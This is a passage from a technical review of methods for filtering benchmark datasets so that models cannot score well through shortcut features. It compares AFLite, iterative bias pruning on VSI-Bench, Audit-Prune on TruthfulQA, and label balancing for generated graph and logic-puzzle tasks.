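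Le Bras and colleagues also made a milder version with 182,000 items to test whether filtering improves training data. They trained RoBERTa on it and tested the model on HANS, using only pairs for which entailment is the wrong answer. On pairs that share many words, it scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random subset of the same size. On the two harder kinds of pairs, it scored 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. On two broader collections of tests, it scored about the same as the model trained on the full dataset. If the milder version also has a surplus of neutral items, part of the HANS gain could come from the model answering "entailment" less often.

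### Rich embeddings or a short list of features

AFLite's embeddings can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to list. In WinoGrande, the filter removed many questions in which the right answer matched the tone of the sentence. One was about a monkey that loved playing with balls and ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A model could choose the balls just because "loved" and "exciting" are both positive. This pattern depends on how two parts of the sentence relate, so the word-association filter could not detect it.

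The same example shows the danger that filtering will remove what a benchmark is meant to test. Sakaguchi and colleagues count the link between loving a toy and finding it exciting as a bias, but people make this link too, and it is arguably the kind of common sense that WinoGrande should test.

The danger is greater because the model that makes the embeddings has already trained on the task. For SNLI, RoBERTa trained on a random 10% of the labelled training examples before producing embeddings. A high predictability score may therefore mean only that RoBERTa has learned to solve that kind of item without shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete items that are genuinely easy. One deleted pair had a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and the hypothesis "A man smiles."

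Human accuracy supports this concern, falling from 88.1% on the full dataset to 82.3%, 80.3% and 77.8% as the embeddings became stronger. Removing shortcuts alone should not make the task this much harder for people, who are unlikely to depend on them. Some of the remaining items also have doubtful labels. One pairs a premise about an older gentleman speaking at a podium with the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech. It is labeled "neutral", although many readers would call it an entailment.

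Insufficient features avoid this problem because they do not contain the target signal. Namjoo and colleagues also use this point to distinguish their six-feature filter from AFLite. Embeddings from a network that could find triangles would reveal the target signal, as the clustering coefficient does, so AFLite would delete the graphs with the most recognizable triangles. However, a filter with a short list of features misses any shortcut outside that list.

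A designer can combine the two approaches by running AFLite's loop on insufficient features. This would add little computation to the 2021 filter, since each round needs only a few logistic regressions. The designer can then use rich embeddings to look for shortcuts, by examining the items that the embeddings make most predictable. If the designer judges that these items share a shortcut, they add a feature for it to the list. This takes more human effort than automatic deletion, but it lets a person decide what counts as a shortcut.

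### Keeping biased items in the training set

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue against filtering training data when the aim is to measure robustness. They think no filter removes every shortcut, and that the shortcuts that remain are harder to notice and study. They propose training sets that consist almost entirely of items a shortcut can solve, and test sets of items on which it fails. A model can then do well only if it learns more than the shortcut. These sets would supplement a dataset's ordinary training and test sets, and Reif and Schwartz do not suggest collecting biased data on purpose.

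They tried three ways to find items on which a shortcut fails. One selects the items that a model consistently gets wrong during training, and another does the same with a model that receives only part of the input. The third groups similar items and selects those whose label is uncommon in their group. On the MNLI test items selected by the third method, RoBERTa-large scored 71.9% after training on either the full data or a random subset, but 50.5% after training on the biased items alone. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by only about two points, so it still learned to do well on typical examples from the biased items.

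Returning 20% of the removed items to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy across four datasets. Returning more items helped much less, which Reif and Schwartz take as a sign that models need to improve as well as data. Two existing methods for reducing bias gained less than three points when applied to only the biased items.

Le Bras and colleagues' results on images also suggest that deleting training data can hurt a model's performance. They used AFLite to cut ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to 40% of its size. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, their strongest model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on everything. For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues compromised by keeping the roughly 31,000 deleted questions out of the test set but releasing them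 as extra training data.

Reif and Schwartz's design has the same weakness as VQA-CP. On a dataset where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, RoBERTa-large scored 31.3% after training on biased items. Because there are only two possible answers, a developer could score 68.7% by reversing every prediction, without improving the model. The design also matters less for language models that answer from a prompt and never train on the benchmark, a case Reif and Schwartz did not test.

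Filtering the training data does matter for the 2021 graph tasks, because graph neural networks train on the benchmark's own data. Filtering both the training and test sets tests whether a network can learn shape when counting edges does not help, while filtering only the test set tests whether it learns shape even though counting edges usually works on the training data. Tolmachev and colleagues wanted to know whether these networks can learn shape at all, so they had good reason to filter both sets.

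## Tests of filters that see only part of the input

The 2021 paper includes no random-removal control and no re-audit of the filtered graphs. Two later studies provide some of the missing evidence for other kinds of benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, filtered questions about videos using classifiers that were not given the videos, and Namjoo and colleagues filtered TruthfulQA using a classifier that did not see the questions.

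### The test-set stress test

A benchmark of visual skill should be unsolvable without its images or videos. To check this, Brown and colleagues train a language model on only the text of the benchmark's own questions. They use cross-validation, usually with five folds, which tests each question once. A question's bias score is the model's confidence in the right answer.

The text-only model is an insufficient baseline because a question such as "How many chairs are in this room?" has different answers for different rooms. For their test-set stress test, Brown and colleagues train on the test questions themselves because a separate training set might lack quirks that arose when the benchmark's makers sampled or edited the test.

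A language model gets some questions right from general knowledge, without any training on the benchmark. Brown and colleagues therefore subtract this zero-shot score from the model's cross-validated score to measure how much the benchmark's own patterns add. In the 2026 revision of their paper, the gain is 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which uses still images, and about zero on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with pictures. The first version, from November 2025, reported these gains as 31.4, 33.3 and 8.6 points.

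Programs generate the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench from templates, which creates some crude patterns. In VSI-Bench's questions about the order in which objects appear, all 50 correct answers that include a clock put it fourth. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, reports that always answering "2" scores 62% on the original's counting questions.

A benchmark can show a gain of zero even when a model can answer many of its questions without the pictures. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes images and text, scored 49.4% on MMMU with the pictures and 42.8% without them. Most of its score came from knowledge it already had or from clues in the text, and training on other MMMU questions would add little to either.

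VSI-Bench has almost 18 questions for each of its 288 scenes, so a random split puts questions about the same room in both the training and test folds. A text-only model might recognize a room from the objects mentioned in the questions, then reuse something it learned about that room. Grouping the folds by scene prevents this. Any remaining gain must come from patterns that hold across scenes, which a model could also learn from other data made by the same generator.

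### How Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues first checked whether a video model would learn these patterns. They used VSI-Bench's procedure to make 10,000 new questions about other scenes and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7% to 57.1%. When they withheld the video, its score rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9% to 44.7%, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without the video. (These are average scores, not plain accuracies, because numerical answers earn partial credit for being close.)

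Their remedy, iterative bias pruning, is a loop much like AFLite's. It deletes a small batch of the questions with the highest bias scores, rescores the rest, and stops when no score is above a threshold or it has deleted a set number of questions.

For VSI-Bench, the scores came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were hand-made features, such as the objects named in a question. A random forest trains in minutes without special hardware, and researchers can see which features it relied on.

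Brown and colleagues created VSI-Bench-Debiased, the best-known product of this work, by filtering questions by hand in a pilot rather than with the automated loop. They used a different approach for each question type and kept 2,362 questions. On this set, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B scored 32.0% without the video, down from 44.7%, and 48.7% with it, down from 57.1%. The gap between the two scores, which measures how much the video helps, widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. The table compares this with random removal and several automated runs.

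| How questions were removed | Share removed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 12.4 |
| At random | 54% | 12.4 |
| Loop, ranking multiple-choice and numerical questions separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Loop, equal share of each question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Loop, same share of each type as the hand filter (two runs) | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 |
| By hand | 54% | 16.7 |

The random-removal control rules out the smaller size of the set as an explanation, since the gap averaged 12.4 over ten draws, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The hand filter also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues checked this by removing questions at random, but in the same numbers from each type as the filter had, and the gap was again 12.4.

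The automated loop widened the gap by about half as much as the hand filter did, so the 16.7 figure is not evidence of what the loop can do. The loop's first setting had no effect on the gap. Yet the average bias score of the remaining multiple-choice questions fell from 0.337 after 200 deletions to 0.270 after 1,000. Deleting the items with the highest scores will usually lower the average of those that remain, so the filter needs to be tested with a different model.

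Brown and colleagues deleted 100 of MMMU's 900 questions, choosing those with the largest gain from training. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B went from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that random removal produced. When the stress test detects almost no learnable pattern, as on MMMU, pruning by its scores seems to do no more than random deletion.

Filtering had the largest effect on models that had trained on similar data. For Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial questions about video, the gap between scores with and without the video widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points on the hand-filtered set. For five general-purpose models, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Their scores mostly fell by similar amounts with and without the video, so the deleted questions had been easier for them either way.

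### The missing re-audit

The blind score of 32.0% on VSI-Bench-Debiased comes from a model that had learned the patterns of the unfiltered data. Brown and colleagues did not cross-validate a new text-only model on the 2,362 remaining questions. As in the earlier example with two cells, a new model might correctly answer questions that the old one gets wrong, for instance if the filter had removed too many rooms with two chairs and so reversed a pattern.

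Some outside evidence suggests that the original patterns are weaker but still present after filtering. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for InternVL3-8B after text-only training on spatial questions. The model's score rose from 42.1% to 50.2% on VSI-Bench and about half as much, from 38.5% to 42.4%, on the filtered set, VSI-Bench-Debiased. This test also used outside training data, so it cannot detect a reversal.

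### What the choice of baseline changes

On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the random forest scored 61.4%, while always giving the most frequent answer scored 29.9%. The random forest relied almost entirely on one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a dishwasher's size can be estimated without seeing it. The average is a poor estimate for ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

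It is debatable whether knowing the size of a dishwasher is a shortcut. Brown and colleagues count any pattern that makes the video unnecessary as a shortcut, whether it reflects the real world or an accident of sampling. This is a reasonable rule for a benchmark meant to measure sight. Models differ in how much they use such knowledge. When *ReVSI* replaced the video with black frames, InternVL3.5-38B still scored 48.6% on object sizes, compared with 70.2% on real videos. Qwen3-VL-32B scored a similar 68.6% on real videos but only 0.3% on black frames.

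The random forest also shows how easy it is to design a feature that leaks the label. Some of the candidate features for CV-Bench recorded how often a question's right answer had been right in the training folds. Computing this for a test question requires the answer that the classifier is supposed to predict. The revised paper marks such features and excludes them from its reported scores. The graph equivalent would be the share of training graphs with the same number of edges as the test graph that also have its label. A safe version would be the share of those graphs that contain a triangle, which the program can compute without knowing the test graph's label.

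Different baselines also flag different questions. The language model and the random forest each flagged 200 questions for removal, but only about 19 were on both lists, compared with about eight expected by chance. The forest often flagged questions about object size, and the language model almost never did. One likely reason is that Brown and colleagues ranked the language model's questions by the gain from training, and the model could already judge the size of common objects. Swapping one language model for another changed about 40% of the top 1,000 questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

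Neither baseline can detect a wrong label. *ReVSI* inspected VSI-Bench's questions on counting, object size and room size and found frequent errors, largely because a program had taken the answers from imperfect 3D scans. As with HellaSwag, mislabeled questions tend to survive the filter, here because a text-only model often fails to predict the incorrect label.

### Six surface features of TruthfulQA answers

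Namjoo and colleagues started from a much weaker baseline, so that they could be sure of what it measures. Their logistic regression receives six numbers for each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- its rate of hedging words, such as "probably"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

The true and false answers to each question were kept in the same fold. The classifier had an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUC of 0.715.

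Most of this comes from negation. Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing the two negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature lowers it only to 0.707.

Their audit of 13 other benchmarks found that leakage varied widely. The AUC was 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs real medical conclusions with machine-written false ones, but close to chance, at 0.509, on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Shortcuts can also pass from one benchmark to another. Of HaluBench's 14,900 items, 10,000 come from HaluEval QA, and the six features reach an AUC of 0.971 on those items.

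### How Audit-Prune removes and restores pairs

The filter, Audit-Prune, looks for the largest set of question pairs on which the six features reach an AUC of no more than a threshold θ. Checking every subset is impossible, so it removes one pair at a time. Each pair's score measures how much it supports the pattern that the classifier uses:

b = sum of |β| × |d|, over the features for which d and D have the same sign

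For each feature, d is the true answer's value minus the false answer's value, in standard deviations. D is the average of d over all the remaining pairs, and β is the feature's weight in the logistic regression.

Suppose true answers tend to have more negations and more words, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for length. In one pair, the true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations but 0.5 lower on length. Negation contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Length contributes nothing because the pair goes against the trend on that feature. A pair that went against the trend on every feature would score zero, so the filter would keep it as a counterexample.

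1. Fit the logistic regression on the remaining pairs and compute b for each.
2. Remove the pair with the highest b.
3. Refit the classifier and measure the AUC again by cross-validation. Repeat from step 1 until the AUC is at or below θ.
4. Go through the removed pairs and restore each one that leaves the AUC at or below θ. Make further passes until no more pairs can return.

The classifier scores the same pairs it was trained on. With only six weights, it can memorize very little about hundreds of pairs, so this isn't the problem it would be for a large model. The cross-validation in step 3 still measures leakage on held-out pairs.

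With θ = 0.53, the filter removed 403 of the 790 pairs and then restored 89, producing TruthfulQA-476. On this set, the six features reach an accuracy of 52.2% and an AUC of 0.528. A permutation test, which compares this AUC with those from randomly swapped labels, gives a p-value of 0.048, so a trace of the pattern is still just detectable. The AUC probably understates the remaining pattern somewhat, because the filter chose the pairs to satisfy this same audit.

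Namjoo and colleagues also tested a version that computes b once and removes pairs in the resulting order. It never got the AUC below 0.583, however many pairs it removed. At θ = 0.59, it kept 471 pairs, whereas Audit-Prune kept 596. Audit-Prune restored no pairs at that threshold, so the two methods differed only in whether they refitted the classifier. This comparison isolates the effect of retraining better than the AFLite results, which combined several changes.

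Unlike AFLite, Audit-Prune can correct some of its mistakes by restoring pairs, but it can still remove more pairs than necessary. It kept 536 pairs at θ = 0.56 but only 497 at the looser limit of 0.57, even though the 536 pairs would also have met that limit.

### Comparison with AFLite and random removal

Namjoo and colleagues adapted AFLite to delete whole pairs, ten per round, using embeddings of the answers. They stopped it at the same sizes as Audit-Prune and ran the six-feature audit on each resulting subset. They also measured how closely each subset's ranking of 14 language models matched the full benchmark's ranking. The table gives the results for 476 pairs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

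| Filter | Accuracy of the six features | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 52.2% | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| AFLite | 58.1% | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Random removal | 69.2% | 0.715 | 0.945 |

As expected, random removal left the leakage unchanged. AFLite removed a little over half of it, even without explicit features for negation or length. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because the audit uses the six features that Audit-Prune was built to balance. An audit with embeddings might favour AFLite, as the embedding-based measure did for WinoGrande.

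The model rankings were fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.915 for Audit-Prune. In a larger control with 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.961, and 8% of the subsets fell below 0.915. The filter may therefore have changed the order slightly more than random removal would, but it stayed within the normal range. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because all 476 pairs are also in the full benchmark, which raises the correlation. The 14 models also range from a small version of GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B, and such different models are easy to rank.

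### Test sets with reversed cues

To find out whether filtering changes what a model learns, Namjoo and colleagues built a test set in which relying on surface features leads to the wrong answer. A language model wrote 131 questions about common misconceptions. Each true answer is a short, plain statement, and each false answer is longer, opens with a negation and contains a hedge. For example, the true answer to whether juice cleanses detox the body is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets," while the false one starts with "Nothing" and praises fresh juice. A second language model and then the researchers checked the answers.

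They trained classifiers to tell true answers from false ones, using embeddings from nine language models. Each classifier was trained on the full TruthfulQA, 476 random pairs, or TruthfulQA-476. The table gives the share of reversed pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer (chance is 50%). It includes only the five models for which the difference between full and filtered data was statistically significant.

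| Model providing the embeddings | Full (790) | Random (476) | TruthfulQA-476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |

The classifiers trained on the full benchmark often did worse than chance on the test set, so they had learned the surface cues. Filtering improved accuracy in five of the nine cases, though two of those five stayed below 50%, and it made little difference in the other four. Removing examples at random did not help. The test set exaggerates the cues. Its false answers are 4 to 10 words longer than its true ones, whereas in TruthfulQA the true answers are longer, by less than one word on average.

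The six-feature classifier itself got all 131 reversed pairs wrong, even after training on TruthfulQA-476. Filtering had made the pattern too weak to predict much within TruthfulQA, but the classifier still learned a slight preference from what remained. When the cues in the answers are exaggerated, that slight preference is enough to decide every pair. An AUC near 0.5 therefore does not guarantee that a classifier has learned nothing from the shortcut features.

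A second test set has 131 ordinary factual questions. A language model wrote the answers without being told to use or reverse the cues. None of the nine classifiers' scores on this set changed significantly, so filtering did not seem to hurt their performance. The six-feature classifier scored 59.5% after training on the full benchmark and 67.9% after training on TruthfulQA-476. This means the ordinary test set also has surface patterns, and a model could get part of its score there without judging truth.

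### The objection about negation

A denial is often a reasonable answer to a TruthfulQA question, so a filter that treats negation as a shortcut will delete some sound questions just because their true answers are naturally phrased as denials.

The list of deleted pairs supports this concern. All 37 of TruthfulQA's categories survive, and Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, but some categories lost a much larger share of their pairs than others. Only 6 of 22 pairs about superstitions remain, along with 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. A model that is unusually prone to repeating superstitions would lose fewer points on TruthfulQA-476 than on the full benchmark.

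There is also a good case for the filter, because a model that denied everything would do well on the original benchmark without knowing which beliefs are false, and the reversed test set shows that negated answers are not always true. The arguments for and against the filter are both correct, so the decision depends on what the benchmark is for. A designer who wants to know whether models resist familiar myths might accept negation as part of the task and balance only the other four features. The starting AUC would then be 0.592 instead of 0.715, and the filter could probably keep many more pairs.

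### A filter built on a capable model

A designer could avoid choosing features by using a strong language model to find items that are solvable from part of the input. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. For each question, Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, eight times in shuffled order, and removed the question if the model answered correctly at least five times. This left 8,128 questions.

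Haiku then scored 20.4% on the remaining questions without seeing them, below the chance level of 25%. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Ovcharov tested 18 such models and corrected for their bias toward certain answer letters. Fourteen then scored within about three points of chance, but four stronger ones remained 8 to 27 points above it because the filter had left many shortcuts that they could exploit and Haiku could not.

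Simple features would have revealed almost none of this leakage. Choosing the longest option is right 27.8% of the time, and choosing the one with the most words is right 30.1%. Ovcharov attributes the leakage to plausibility, because many wrong options misstate the law and a model that knows the law can recognize the one that does not. The exam is partly meant to test that knowledge, so it is again unclear how much of the 51.5% is a shortcut.

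The six features of Namjoo and colleagues miss everything outside the list, but what they measure doesn't change when language models improve. A stronger classifier could predict the labels better by combining the six numbers, but only up to a limit set by how evenly the labels are mixed among items with the same six values. A filter like Ovcharov's has no such fixed limit, because a model with more knowledge can infer more from the same options.

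### How far the results carry over to generated data

People wrote the questions in TruthfulQA, and VSI-Bench consists of question templates filled with measurements of real rooms. The results therefore apply only partly to benchmarks that a program generates from scratch, such as the 2021 graphs.

Generated data avoid some of the difficulties. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench and Namjoo and colleagues removed 40% of TruthfulQA, but a graph generator can replace whatever a filter removes. The dispute over negation also has no close parallel in graph data, because an edge count does not express the presence of a triangle the way "no" expresses a denial. A language model's knowledge of law or kitchen appliances does not help it guess whether a random graph has a triangle.

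The filtering procedure should carry over better, because refitting the classifier, keeping related items in one fold and comparing with random removal do not depend on who wrote the items. The results for Cambrian-S and the trained LLaVA-Video-7B are especially relevant. Filtering mattered most for models that had trained on data resembling the test, and the graph neural networks of 2021 had also trained on such data.

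## When random generation already gives the label away

Before filtering, Tolmachev and colleagues' baseline scored 87% on the triangle candidates and 82.5% on the clique candidates. A filter can weaken the shortcuts behind these scores by discarding items that the shortcuts label correctly, but only if the generator has also produced items that they mislabel.

### Where the two graph generators may leak

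The triangle generator starts from two kinds of graph. In one kind, it joins nodes at random. In the other, it scatters nodes on a plane and joins each to its nearest neighbours. It then deletes edges that belong to triangles until one triangle or none is left.

Tolmachev and colleagues do not explain what determines whether a graph ends up with one triangle or none, or which features the baseline used to reach 87%, so this explanation is inferred from their description. Suppose the program stops deleting edges as soon as at most one triangle remains. A sparse random graph with no triangles then keeps all its edges and is labeled "no". A graph that starts with many triangles will usually lose them a few at a time, stop at one, and be labeled "yes". The label would then depend largely on the graph's initial density, which the edge and degree counts probably still reflect after the deletions.

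The kind of starting graph could also give away the label. Two points that are both close to a third are often close to each other, so nearest-neighbour graphs contain many triangles. If these graphs supply most of the "yes" items, any feature that distinguishes them from random graphs predicts the label. Degree counts might be one such feature, because every point in a nearest-neighbour graph starts with at least a fixed number of neighbours, while some nodes in a random graph can have very few.

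Alternatively, the program might choose the label first and delete one more edge when it needs a "no". The two versions of a starting graph would then differ by only one edge. That is a weak clue when edge counts vary widely, so it would not easily explain 87%. Anyone who runs the published scripts could settle the question by comparing the labels with the kind of starting graph and the number of deleted edges.

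The clique generator grows a base graph of 5 to 20 nodes by the Barabási–Albert process. Each new node connects to two existing nodes, favouring those that already have many edges. The base can therefore contain triangles but no accidental clique of four, because the last node added to such a clique would need edges to three earlier nodes. The generator then attaches a clique of four to each of two base nodes.

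The size of the base probably leaks the label. In the usual version of the process, a five-node base has six edges. Two of its nodes could be four steps apart only if the base were a single path, which has four edges, so no two of them are. If the attachment nodes belong to the cliques, every candidate with a five-node base is therefore labeled "near", while candidates with larger bases can have either label. The number of edges gives no further information, because the process fixes it once the number of nodes is known.

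Node degrees may also leak the label. The process creates a few hubs, which are nodes with many edges that are close to almost every other node, so a clique attached to a hub is likely to be near the other clique. The features that count edges by the degrees of their two ends can indicate that a clique is attached to a hub, because three of the clique's nodes have degree three and the attachment node has a higher degree.

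### Why more edges make a triangle likelier

These guesses rely on the fact that adding an edge to a graph can create a triangle but never destroy one. Suppose a program picks a graph at random from all those with a given number of nodes and edges. Adding one randomly chosen missing edge turns it into a random graph with one more edge. So for a fixed number of nodes, the share of graphs with a triangle cannot fall as the number of edges rises.

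The clique task has a similar bias. For a fixed set of nodes, adding an edge can shorten the distance between two cliques but never lengthen it.

The share of random graphs that contain a triangle can rise steeply with density. About 15% of large random graphs contain one when nodes have one neighbour on average, and about 99% do when they have three. If a generator varies density across this range, a classifier can predict most labels from density alone, even though every graph is random and every label is correct.

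The 2021 rule of at most one triangle complicates this argument, because an extra edge may create a second triangle and disqualify the graph. The argument applies to the starting graphs, before the program deletes anything.

### An exact case with four nodes

Four numbered nodes have six possible edges, few enough to count every graph. With three edges, there are 20 possible graphs, and four of them contain a triangle. With four edges, there are 15 possible graphs. In 12 of them, the two missing edges share a node, so the other three nodes form a triangle. The remaining three graphs are squares.

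Suppose a generator picks two, three, four or five edges with equal probability and then picks a random graph with that many edges. The table shows the expected result for 1,000 candidates, where "yes" means the graph contains at least one triangle.

| Edges | Possible graphs | Share with a triangle | Candidates (yes / no) | Kept after balancing (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0% | 0 / 250 | 0 / 0 |
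| 3 | 20 | 20% | 50 / 200 | 50 / 50 |
| 4 | 15 | 80% | 200 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 5 | 6 | 100% | 250 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Exactly half the candidates contain a triangle. Yet the rule "yes if there are at least four edges" correctly labels all the graphs with two or five edges and 80% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 90%.

Balancing the answers across a whole dataset is therefore not enough. *Less is More* (2025), which trains and tests language models on questions about graphs, caps how many questions can share the same answer. This stops a model from scoring well by always giving the most common answer, but it leaves any link between the edge count and the answer in place.

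A designer has to balance the labels within each edge count to remove the link. The cells with two and five edges each contain only one label, so they can't be balanced and must be dropped. Balancing the other two leaves 200 graphs, or 20% of the candidates.

As in the earlier example with two cells, using one weight for all candidates would not be enough. It would also keep 200 graphs and lower the rule's accuracy to 50%, but a new classifier that learns a separate answer for each edge count would score about 78%.

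Dropping the two one-label cells loses little here, because the edge count is a legitimate way to answer these items. In larger graphs, a cell may contain a single label only because graphs with the other label are rare. Generating more candidates eventually fills that kind of gap, but it can never produce a two-edge graph with a triangle.

The 200 balanced graphs would still fail a re-audit with the full set of 2021 features. The triangle is the only three-edge graph that leaves a node with no edges, and the only four-edge graphs with a node of degree three are those that contain a triangle. Degree counts therefore determine the label of every four-node graph, so the 2021 features are sufficient for graphs this small. A generator needs larger graphs, such as the seven-node pair described earlier, for one cell to contain both labels.

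### The same leak in logic puzzles

Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles, called SimpleLogic, leak the label in the same way, because a statement is more likely to be provable when the puzzle has more rules. They also found this correlation in puzzles from their second generator, which sets the truth of each statement first, and in puzzles drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Uniform drawing has the further drawback that over 99.99% of the puzzles have the maximum of 30 statements and 120 rules, because there are far more ways to fill a large puzzle than a small one.

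They then removed the rule count as a clue. "True" and "false" had to be equally common at each rule count, while the distribution of rule counts and the size of the dataset had to stay the same. Just deleting surplus puzzles with the more common label would have balanced the labels, but it would have shrunk the dataset and changed the distribution, leaving 6,822 of the 6,860 puzzles with 38 rules but only 339 of the 2,322 with 80.

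They therefore generated about 5.6 million puzzles, ten times as many as they needed, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. But they balanced only the puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the total. Extending this to 110 rules would have required generating more than 100 times as many puzzles as the finished set contains and taken about 200 hours.

The balanced set let them test whether the clue had been limiting BERT's performance. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) later repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers*. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the second generator's puzzles with four-, five- and six-step proofs, after training on original or balanced puzzles from the first.

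| Experiment and training data | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, original | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, balanced | 93.1% | 81.3% | 68.1% |
| Enström and colleagues, original | 83.8% | 65.6% | 50.0% |
| Enström and colleagues, balanced | 87.6% | 72.6% | 57.2% |

Accuracy was lower throughout in the repeated experiment, but balancing helped in both. The balanced set is as large as the original, so the amount of data does not explain the gain.

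Most of the problem remained, however. On six-step puzzles, the BERT model trained on balanced data scored 97.0% with the first generator's original puzzles, almost 29 points more than with the second generator's. Training on both generators together did not help either. The resulting model scored 55.2% on six-step puzzles from a slightly altered version of the second generator. BERT is large enough for the task, since Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that lets it solve every puzzle of up to ten steps, but training did not find such weights.

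The remaining failure occurs partly because the puzzles contain many other clues. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) uses the same two generators and measures how strongly ten features correlate with the label. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The table gives some of the results.

| Feature | First generator | Second generator |
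|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Times the queried statement appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| Times it appears as a rule's conclusion | 0.49 | 0.09 |

On the first generator, the rule count predicts the label less well than two clues about the queried statement. Three of the features also correlate with the label in opposite directions on the two generators, so a model that learned them from one set of puzzles would be pushed toward wrong answers on the other.

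Vompa and Tammet had already balanced their puzzles by label and depth, but the effect of balancing depends on how depth is measured. For a provable statement, depth is the length of the shortest proof. An unprovable statement has no proof, so a designer has to measure the search for one instead. Zhang and colleagues searched backwards from the queried statement. Vompa and Tammet found that when puzzles are balanced by that measure, a forward search from the facts still tends to end early in the unprovable ones, so a long forward chain suggests that the answer is "true". They balanced the forward depth instead, and later weakened the correlations in the table by generating puzzles in pairs.

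Puzzles that need deep proofs are also rare in random data. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of puzzles falls exponentially with proof depth, even when they held the numbers of statements, rules and facts constant. Balancing by depth therefore means discarding many shallow puzzles.

How much these clues harm a model depends on how it learns to answer. Enström and colleagues trained BART, a text-generating model about as large as BERT, to name one applicable rule at a time, while an ordinary program applied the rule and updated the list of facts. This system scored above 99.8% overall on every test set, no matter which generator produced its training data. The program does part of the reasoning, and the total number of rules helps little in choosing the next rule.

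Even when BART was trained to write the whole proof at once, it did worse after training on the original data than on the balanced data, scoring 63.4% versus 71.6% on the second generator's six-step puzzles. Much larger models can solve the puzzles without the program. Vompa and Tammet report that Qwen 3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored above 90% on puzzles from both generators when it wrote out its reasoning, without any training on them.

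### How many extra items balancing requires

A short formula gives the cost of balancing a cell. If a share P of its items have the commoner label, balancing keeps a fraction 2(1 − P) of them, by the same arithmetic as for a single shortcut. To end up with as many items as before, the designer has to start with k times as many, where k × 2(1 − P) = 1. This gives

k = 1 / (2(1 − P))

If the mix of cells has to stay the same, the most lopsided cell determines k for the whole dataset, because generation must continue until that cell is full. Zhang and colleagues calculated how k grows as a designer balances more features of the puzzles at once. They started with the number of facts, then added the branching factor, and then the number of rules. The branching factor is the average number of statements in a rule, counting each fact as a rule with one statement. Rules with more conditions are harder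 to satisfy, so a high branching factor makes "true" less likely.

| Cell | P | k from the formula | k reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, same branching factor, 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The small difference in the first row probably comes from rounding P. In the four-node example, the cells with three and four edges have P = 0.8 and need k = 2.5. The cells with two and five edges have P = 1, so no finite k is enough.

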